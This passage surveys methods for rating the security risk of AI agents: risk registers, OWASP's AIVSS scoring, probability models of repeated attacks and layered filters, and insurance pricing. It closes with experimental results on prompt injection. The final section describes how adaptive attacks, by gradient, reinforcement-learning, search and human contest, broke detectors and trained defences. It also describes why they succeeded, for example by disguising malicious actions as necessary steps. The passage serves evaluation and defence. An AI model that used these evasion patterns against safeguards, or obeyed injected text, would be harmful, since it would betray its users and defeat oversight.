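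Requiring both minimums also removes rare but severe risks from the list. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would need no explicit mitigation at either company. MATRA, by contrast, never scores a High-impact scenario below Moderate. An organisation using ARC could avoid this problem by treating every risk with an impact of 5 as relevant.

Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even after a team has added several controls, and they tell organisations to evaluate it. Two common causes are that a filter trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and that two capabilities may be more dangerous together than apart. But neither worked example rates the risks again after adding controls. The Researcher example ends with a list of 17 controls for the relevant risks. For website injection, the suggested controls are an injection detector, filtering of web content, and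 a structured search interface in place of page scraping, but the example gives no estimate of how far these would reduce the likelihood from its initial rating of 5.

Some of the initial ratings already reflect safeguards. Tool poisoning has an impact rating of 2 partly because each request runs in an isolated container, and memory poisoning has a likelihood rating of 1 partly because the memory store is protected. The register therefore mixes inherent and residual ratings in the same column.

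This can hide a control that the whole rating depends on. Because the protected store makes memory poisoning "not relevant", the team does not have to adopt any of the register's memory controls. A developer might later let Researcher save notes from the pages it reads, as the shop's assistant does with customers' emails. That would remove the protection but leave the old rating in the register. Recording two ratings, one that ignores existing safeguards and one that counts them, would make the dependence visible.

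The example's impact ratings also rest on conflicting assumptions about human review. Poor model alignment gets only a 2 because a person verifies Researcher's output, but unqualified advice gets a 4 because users are likely to trust the output. If the second assumption is right, several impact ratings are too low.

The strongest argument for ARC is that developers without security training can complete the form and a central team can audit the answers. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

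### CVSS and its extension to agents

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor records facts such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much harm would follow in the vulnerable system and in systems connected to it. Version 4.0 converts these facts into a score using a table of 270 entries.

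*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that CVSS does not measure how easily instructions in text can hijack an agent, or how much more dangerous two skills become when combined. For example, a skill that reads private files and another that sends web requests might each get a low score, although together they allow data theft.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and adds an amount for the agent's design. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) mentioned plans for version 1.0 in 2026, but version 0.8 still appears to be the latest in early December.

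The calculation has two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features of the agent. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial controls and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores are Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

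### The same flaw in two designs

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false content in a company database, and a public relations agent that draws on the database then leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8. The table compares OWASP's ratings for this agent with illustrative ratings, based on OWASP's scoring guide, for a hypothetical read-only assistant that answers employees' questions from the same poisoned database.

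| Factor | What it measures | Public relations agent | Read-only assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human sign-off | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tools | Breadth and power of external tools | 0.5 | 0 |
| Language | Control through natural language | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Context | Use of surrounding data to decide | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Different results from the same input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
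| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing decisions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory across sessions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Identity | Changing roles or permissions | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own prompts, tools or code | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **7.5** | **3.0** |

With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the public relations agent's uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, and its score is 8.9. The assistant's uplift is 4.2 × 0.30 × 0.97, or about 1.2, and its score is 7.0. Both scores fall in the High band. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent when they set priorities, so the flaw has the same priority in both designs, even though the assistant cannot act, has no tools and works alone.

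Small judgements can also change the severity band. If an assessor decides that the assistant does not use context, its factor sum falls to 2.5 and its score falls to 6.8, which is Medium.

Keeping the CVSS score at 5.8 isolates the effect of the ten factors. In practice, an assessor might give the assistant a lower CVSS score as well, since it can leak information only to the employee who asks. The deployment design would then count twice, in the CVSS score and in the uplift.

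OWASP's own factor ratings are open to dispute too. OWASP gives the public relations agent the full mark for self-modification because retrieval changes the information it works from. But the scoring guide reserves that mark for agents that can alter their tools, control flow or code. A rating of 0 would reduce the agent's score from 8.9 to 8.4.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) makes this kind of comparison on a larger scale. It covers the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and scores 48 threats across five architectures, with a separate score for each architecture where a threat applies. Eight threats reached High in at least one architecture. The scores use AIVSS version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, so they are not comparable with version 0.8 scores.

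Aviv and colleagues then built a testbed and demonstrated attacks covering all eight High threats. Severity scores are useful for choosing what to test, because a wrong score can waste effort but does not by itself lead to a deployment being approved. However, these attacks do not show that the other 40 threats deserved their lower scores.

### How AIVSS handles controls

The next table lists the OWASP example closest to each failure mode. All ten of OWASP's published examples assume weak or absent controls, so none includes a residual score. The last column adds one by applying the factor for strong controls.

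| Failure mode | Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | With strong controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Identity abuse | An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Supply-chain compromise | A malicious library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
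| Excessive agency | A hijacked agent infects internal systems through its code tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Memory poisoning | An employee poisons an agent's database | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |

No score can exceed 10, so strong controls cap every finding at 6.7, which is Medium. All ten of OWASP's examples would become Medium. A company that blocks releases only for High or Critical findings could therefore approve a release with any of these findings by showing that its controls are strong. The result also conflicts with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as a floor, because the malicious library's score falls from 9.3 to 6.5 once the agent and its controls are included.

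OWASP counts a control as strong only if it works under real operating conditions and the organisation has validated it. But the definition doesn't require a specific test result, such as a maximum attack success rate, so an adequate control and an excellent one can receive the same 33% reduction, much as in MATRA. OWASP limits the reduction because it believes no control can remove all the risk an agent adds. It calls the 0.67 figure provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their controls work.

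An assessor can also count one control twice. If a person has to approve everything the public relations agent publishes, its autonomy rating falls from 1 to 0 and its score from 8.9 to 8.4. If the assessor also treats the approval step as a partial mitigation, the score falls to 7.0. OWASP gives no rule for choosing between the two treatments.

The formula behaves oddly at both ends of the CVSS scale. The malicious library has a CVSS score of 9.3, so its final score before mitigation is between 9.3 and 10.0 whatever the agent's design. The goal-changing attack has a CVSS score of only 2.1, and most of its final score comes from the agent's features. With the same features, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get 6.3. OWASP concludes that for such findings a company should restrict the agent rather than patch the flaw. That is often good advice for prompt injection, which developers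 cannot fully patch, but the formula would lead to the same advice for a flaw that a patch removes completely.

OWASP warns assessors not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, yet the AIVSS formula adds ten ordinal ratings. It gives acting without approval the same weight as taking instructions in natural language. An agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out (the "lethal trifecta") gets no extra points for the combination.

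Each example score depends on the scenario that OWASP chose, so the scores don't rank the failure modes. Goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten because its example involves an assistant that only gives inaccurate answers. But when OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked access control violations first and placed goal manipulation among the three most severe categories.

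### Threats missing from the lists

A register or scoring scheme is useful only for threats that someone has thought to include. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, using a three-point scale. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and five threats had no coverage in any framework.

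The 65.3% is probably an average score of about 1.96 out of a possible 3, rather than the share of threats that OWASP covers. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers most of the threats in any category. If OWASP covered 65.3% of all threats, it would have to cover at least that share in one category. If the scale starts at 1, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%, and OWASP would be slightly less than halfway between no coverage and full coverage.

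The list of threats has its own weaknesses. An AI model generated about 1,700 candidates, and one certified professional did the initial review. The prompts were for threats that differ in kind from those facing a single model, so the study provides little evidence of how well the frameworks cover a read-only assistant or a lone coding agent. It also does not establish how many of the 193 threats would cause serious harm in practice.

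Still, the result is a reason for caution with multi-agent deployments. The 16 frameworks had the weakest coverage of unpredictable behaviour and data leakage, with average scores of 1.23 and 1.34. An organisation that rates a multi-agent system from a standard list could find few serious risks because the list has few entries for that design. ARC's register, for instance, has only five risks that concern several agents working together. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This excludes speculative threats, but it also excludes new attacks until there is research or an industry case to support them.

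One event can also fall under several entries in a list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) labels 451 records of agent failures with the categories in OWASP's top-ten list, and 350 of the records need more than one label. An assessor who rates each category separately and adds the scores would count the same event several times. The registry avoids this by using the categories only as a searchable index and not assigning them severity.

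## Mathematical models of residual risk

Severity scores can rank agents, but a shop needs a probability to judge whether its assistant will leak customer data this year. Most estimates of this probability rest on two short formulas, one for repeated attempts and one for layered controls. Both depend on assumptions that an attacker has good reason to violate.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each malicious email has a probability p of hijacking the shop's assistant, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

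1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the formula to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400.

Measurement errors accumulate in the same way. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes and each target gets 50 attempts, it will report at least one success on about 39.5% of targets even when no attack worked.

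The formula also assumes that p is the same for every attempt, so it can mislead when p is an average of very different success rates. Suppose 2% of emails that ask the assistant for an address succeed, and none that ask for a refund do. The average is 1%, which gives a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts. But after 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has an 87% chance of getting an address and no chance of getting a refund, an average of 43%.

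*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found differences like this in tests of injected instructions on 13 agent tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, followed the most effective type of injected instruction 77% of the time when the prompt included a warning. With that average, the formula predicts that an attack is almost certain to succeed within ten attempts. Applying the formula to each task separately gives 85%, because the attack hardly ever worked on some tasks.

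With enough attempts per target, an assessor can estimate how much success probabilities vary across targets, as well as their average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a shape set by two parameters, α and β. The share of targets that survive N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, much more slowly than the simple formula implies. For example, if α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the surviving share to about 40% of its previous level.

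This method used 100 attempts per target to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The tests were jailbreaks of chat models, so the fitted values do not carry over to agents. The shape of the curve needs checking too, because *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar pattern in most models but not in Llama 3 8B.

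A persistent attacker also learns, which raises p. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), one defence leaked secrets in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds. The chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts is 33% at the first rate and 98% at the second. Attackers also differ in skill. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest to hijack an email assistant. The teams that beat a text classifier needed 89 attempts on average before their first success, with a reported spread of ±426. If every team had had the same constant chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 89.

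### Layered controls

Suppose the shop puts two filters in front of its assistant and each misses 10% of attacks. The chance that both miss an attack is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses an attack that has already passed the first. If the failures are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that pass the first, and the two together miss 1% of all attacks. If the same attacks beat both filters, the second catches none of the attacks that pass the first, and the two together still miss 10%.

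*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the product rule for any number of layers and notes that people recommend layers without saying how much protection each one adds. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this protection using 560 proposed agent actions that a gate should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

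The next table applies that pattern to the shop's filters. It assumes 20 independent attempts.

| How the two filters fail | Both miss | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 18% |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 5% | 64% |
| On the same attacks | 10% | 88% |

Pairing a judge with a different kind of control worked better. Yang's rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns, and one of the judges missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently, though a formal test did not establish independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems, which they were not written for. Adding a control that misses half of all attacks only halves the risk, even if it fails independently.

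The results also depend on what counts as a miss. One judge often answered "review" instead of "block". Its miss rate was 1.4% if a person catches those cases and 9.8% if nobody does, so the higher figure applies to a company without reviewers.

Correlated failures are an old problem in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written separately for the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Language models may do the same, although it is unclear from Yang's data how much of the judges' overlap came from difficult cases. Estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the method.

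Independence is even more doubtful when an adaptive attacker designs attacks against the particular defence. A joint miss rate of 1% describes a particular collection of attacks, but the attacker does not have to draw from it at random and can reuse any message that gets through. An attacker who can see which filter rejected a message can also find wording that beats the first filter in about ten tries, keep it, and vary the rest for about ten more tries to beat the second, compared with about 100 tries at random. Yang tested no adaptive attacker and warns against treating the results as evidence of protection against one.

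Testing each safeguard separately cannot show how much their failures overlap, even with a skilled attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore also scores every safeguard on the same final prompts, including those an attacker developed against the other safeguards.

### FRIESA-K

The two formulas describe whether an attack gets through, but not what happens next. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a broader calculation called FRIESA-K. It rates one failure path, meaning the sequence of components through which a fault or attack spreads:

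Risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ K

Frequency is how often the threat arises, reachability is whether it can get to the system, and exploitability is how feasible the attack is. Severity is how bad the final outcome is, and amplification is how far the harm spreads along the way. K is control effectiveness, the probability of catastrophe without the control divided by the probability with it.

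Karim and colleagues calculate both probabilities with a Markov model, in which a system moves at random between states and its next move depends only on its current state. The states are safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. The system cannot leave the catastrophic state. A control changes the rates at which the system moves between states, for example by making containment faster.

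A value of K means little without its time horizon, as an invented example with three states shows. A compromised system moves to catastrophe at a rate of 2 per second, so without a control it has a 78% chance of reaching catastrophe within 0.75 seconds. A control that contains the system at the same rate lowers that chance to 48%, and K is about 1.6. Over a hundredth of a second the control has little effect, and K is about 1.01. Over a minute the chances are 100% without the control and 50% with it, and K is 2.

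Karim and colleagues work through two cases. In the first, corrupted sensor data delays a warehouse robot's decision to stop, which leads to a collision. In the second, a corrupted record or malicious instruction enters a bank's loan-processing agent, affects its decisions, combines with a delayed review and spreads into outside workflows. The probability of catastrophe without controls is K times the probability with them.

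| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Catastrophe probability with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| Implied probability without controls | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Share of the probability removed | 35% | 25% |
| Residual-risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |

The parameters are uncalibrated default values that experts assigned, and Karim and colleagues say the scores do not represent money or physical losses and are useful only for comparison. Even the comparison depends mainly on two assigned inputs, severity and amplification. Their product is 2.64 times as high for the robot as for the bank, and the robot's final score is 2.65 times as high. The differences in K and the other inputs almost cancel out, so the Markov model has very little influence on the ranking.

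The formula also leaves out the catastrophe probabilities themselves and uses only their ratio. A control that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 77% to 51% has the same K as one that cuts it from 0.77% to 0.51%. The other inputs have to account for the difference, which brings back the expert judgement that the Markov model was meant to replace. Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations with varying inputs, and the robot's 95th-percentile score was about 6.8 million. The spread of scores reflects uncertainty in the assumptions and includes no observed failures.

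Both cases use a horizon of 0.75 seconds, which is reasonable for a robot that has to stop before it hits someone but suits the banking case poorly, since a loan review takes minutes or days. Karim and colleagues describe the horizon as a short operational window rather than the bank's full assurance period. Their penalty for time that a system spends compromised and unobserved is the part most relevant to a bank, but it is negligible over 0.75 seconds. The fall from 0.30 to 0.22 is therefore not useful for judging the bank's risk over a year.

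### Fitting and calibration

A probability model is calibrated if events it rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Fitting a model means estimating its parameters from data. This helps calibration but does not guarantee it under new conditions.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a defence that marks untrusted text and asks a language model to detect injections, then tested it on real models. The table shows four estimates of attack success after ten attempts.

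| Basis of the estimate | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Simulation with an assumed rule that the defence weakens at each attempt | 99.8% |
| Simulation with measured model behaviour and an assumed 60% detection rate | 86.5% |
| Task-by-task rates measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38% |
| Task-by-task rates measured on Qwen2.5-7B | 0% |

The simulation also assumed that models obey stronger attacks more often. In the measurements behind the second row, one type of attack worked 50% of the time, while the next type, which was supposed to be stronger, worked only 4% of the time. The real tests used fixed attacks, so the first estimate could still hold for an attacker who adapts to the detector.

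*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fits a Markov model to 2,375 moves between five risk levels, counted while a Claude Sonnet agent worked on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. The model covers ordinary work with no attacker, in which an agent might read customer records and then email them outside the company. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was below 5% from any level.

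On 72 new runs, a monitor based on the model caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. This is much better evidence than FRIESA-K has, but fitting a model to data has limits. A statistical test rejected the model's assumption that the next move depends only on the current state. The labels also counted some outgoing emails as violations whether or not the agent had removed the private data. And under the model, every agent eventually commits a violation, because there is no state for finishing a task safely, although only 2 of 67 debugging runs in the data contained a violation.

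*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds tests of whether a Markov model fits the agent's records and uncertainty ranges for the model's estimates. The method predicted success over time to within about five percentage points on held-out records from seven controlled set-ups. Tests on raw records from two widely used agent benchmarks are still to come. The method covers task reliability rather than attacks.

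Other methods estimate rare failures from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme-value theory to extrapolate from the highest risks in a sample to larger numbers of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, with good results. Both methods depend on future queries resembling past ones, which is plausible for ordinary customers but much less so for attackers looking for an exception.

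Incident counts could measure a control's effect more directly. In *Belief at Risk*, Dixon (2026) multiplies an agent's risk by 1 − κ, where κ is the share of incidents that the control prevents. If human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 0.8, equivalent to a K of 5. A fall from five incidents to one also gives 0.8, but those counts are too small to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the control had no effect. The comparison is also fair only if the number of tasks and attacks stays similar. Dixon's incident figures are illustrative, and the case study uses share prices rather than agent failures.

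### Loss and insurance models

An insurer has to estimate the size of losses as well as their frequency. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected payout for each task an agent performs. It multiplies the chance of a claim by the share of the loss attributable to the agent, the share the insurer bears and the expected loss between the deductible and the policy limit.

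Suppose a shop's agent has a 2% chance of causing a $60,000 loss, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit. If 80% of the loss is attributed to the agent and the insurer pays 90% of the covered amount, the expected payout is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $720. To set the premium, the insurer adds a margin and a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

Xu and colleagues report that pricing by customer, task and agent behaviour reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. However, the losses treated as true in that test came from a simulated portfolio and the model's own rules. They also used 1,000 real records of coding agents, but the dollar amounts came from scenarios based on 31 public cases. No insurer has yet published a history of settled claims for AI agents that could supply real rates. Xu and colleagues therefore present their results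 as a way to compare policies, not as final prices. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a simulation to support its proposed system of underwriting and compensation.

Correlation matters even more to an insurer than to a shop with two filters. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year and will usually pay close to that. If all the customers depend on the same model and it has a 1% chance per year of failing for everyone, the expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million when the model fails. Xu and colleagues model this kind of common shock, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies it as a main reason failures of a widely used model are hard to insure.

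Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events through conditional probabilities, can turn expert estimates into annual losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to estimate losses from criminals' use of AI, rather than from failures of deployed agents. Its network starts from a model's benchmark score and multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, but it cannot calculate how success at one stage changes the chance at another. The estimates come from human experts and language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that the language model's estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two similar benchmarks, which shows consistency but does not establish accuracy.

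Estimates made with little data can still be useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government estimate of one in 20,000 was far too low. But nuclear technology changes over decades, whereas the report estimates that the cycle of developing, deploying and learning from agents takes about eight months. Agent insurers will get feedback sooner, but their loss data will also go out of date within months.

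## Experiments on prompt injection against defended agents

The models in the previous section all require an estimate of how often attacks succeed. For prompt injection, researchers and developers measure this by attacking defended agents in controlled tests. Some defences are part of the language model, such as safety training and the instruction hierarchy, which teaches the model to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over text from elsewhere. Others surround the model, such as detectors that scan incoming text and filters that block suspicious output. Published attack success rates against defended systems range from 0% to 100%, depending heavily on who the attacker is, how many tries they get and what kind of agent they attack.

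### How an injection test works

A test needs a user task, a planted instruction, an attacker's goal and a way to check the result. For the shop's assistant, the user task could be an employee's request to summarise the day's support emails. The tester hides an instruction in one of the emails, and the attacker's goal is to make the assistant send the customer list to an outside address. After the run, a program checks whether the assistant called its mail tool with that address. The tester then repeats the test with other tasks, goals and wordings.

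The attack success rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. Suppose a tester builds 100 scenarios, tries ten injections in each, and 20 of the 1,000 injections succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per scenario is also 2% if all 20 successes fall in two scenarios, but it is 20% if they fall in 20 different ones. Developers publish both kinds of rate.

A tester also has to measure how much the defence interferes with the agent's normal work, since an assistant that rejected every email would have an attack success rate of 0% but complete no tasks. The usual measures are the share of user tasks the agent still completes, with and without an attack, and the share of harmless text that a detector flags. If a detector wrongly blocks 1% of the 1,000 customer emails a shop receives each day, ten of them go unanswered.

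Two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established this format. According to Syed and colleagues, InjecAgent tested 30 tool-using agents on 1,054 cases and hijacked one built on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time, and more often when the tester reinforced the planted instruction. AgentDojo, which came later, simulates email, chat and banking tools and lets researchers add their own attacks and defences.

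Fixed attacks go out of date quickly because developers can train against them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) described the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning the latest models pass nearly all of them. For the same reason, OpenAI dropped two of its own older injection tests from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that reports its tests of that model. A model that passes an old test may be robust, or it may only have learned to recognise old attacks.

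### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to separate those two explanations in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks exceeded 90% success against most of the defences.

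The original evaluations had mostly replayed lists of known attacks or run a general attack program that took no account of the defence. The new attacks worked in a loop. The attacker proposes an injection, runs it against the defended system, scores how close it came to the goal, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues built four versions of this loop:

- a gradient method, which calculates how small changes to the text would change the model's output
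- reinforcement learning, which trains a second language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work
- a search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most successful attacks so far
- an online contest, in which more than 500 people looked for injections by hand

The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the ten injection defences.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
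|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on past attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training the model on past attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
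| A hidden check the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark was 2%.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. This did not stop attackers who presented the malicious action as a necessary step in that request. Many injections that got past the detectors read like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

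On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. For the human figure, a scenario counts as broken if any contestant broke it. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a single attacker can do, but a fair indication of the risk to a popular product that thousands of people might attack.

Some of these tests did not involve an agent with tools. The attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase to beat StruQ, and only had to replace one text-sorting task with another to beat Data Sentinel. The search attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger who emails the shop does not get this score, but can download some detectors and practise on a copy.

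Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. The 96% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign is therefore not a forecast of how often real attacks would work, but it does show that the earlier 2% rate wasn't one either.

### Success rates by agent design

Developers have since begun using adaptive attackers themselves. OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, and uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models that OpenAI releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers adaptive attacks on coding, computer-use and browser agents separately, and Anthropic has also run a live bug bounty across different types of agent.

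The next table compares results by deployment design. The Anthropic figures come from accounts of its system cards by VentureBeat, the agency Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. They include results on the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's own system card, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The table shows the share of attacks that succeed, converted for OpenAI's models from the published share that fail. "Safeguards" are protections outside the model, and a dash marks a figure with no breakdown by safeguards.

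| Agent | Model | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | – | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | – | 0% | The Decoder |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
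| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| General, Gray Swan's test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | – | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| General, Gray Swan's test | Claude Fable 5 | 15 | – | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| General, Gray Swan's test | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | – | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| General, OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per attack | – | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
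| General, OpenAI's test | GPT-6 Sol | Average per attack | – | 2.87% | Cross |
| General, OpenAI's test | GPT-6 Astra | Average per attack | – | 0.21% | OpenAI |

The two Claude Opus 4.6 results are the clearest evidence that design matters, because they use the same model and number of attempts. Without safeguards, 200 attempts never succeeded against the coding agent but broke 78.6% of the computer-use tests. Part of the reason may be that a computer-use agent reads everything on the screen, while VentureBeat describes the coding environment as constrained.

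The computer-use attack success rates of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. If so, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with safeguards on, and the 57.1% rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 82%. An assessor could reasonably conclude that this agent was easy to hijack in early 2026, but not that its safeguards removed a quarter of the risk.

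More attempts helped the attacker, though less than the formula for repeated independent attempts predicts. About a fifth of the scenarios withstood 200 attempts, although at a 17.8% success rate per attempt practically all of them should have been broken. Gray Swan found a similar pattern in an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Its attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, whereas the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Success evidently varied between tasks, as in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, so an organisation can learn more from a list of the tasks where attacks succeeded than from the average.

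For coding agents, the attack success rate rises from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8. The later model may be more vulnerable, but Anthropic may also have made the test harder. If Fable 5's rate of 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that worked, 200 attempts per scenario produced an average of 0.82 successes. The attacker could then have broken anywhere from 0.4% to 82% of the scenarios, depending on how those successes were distributed.

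The browser result is the strongest in the table, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. At 95% confidence, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. The Decoder describes Opus 5's near-immunity as a finding about Anthropic's own software. A company that builds a different browser agent on the same model gets the model's training, but not necessarily the protections around it.

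#### Which model is running

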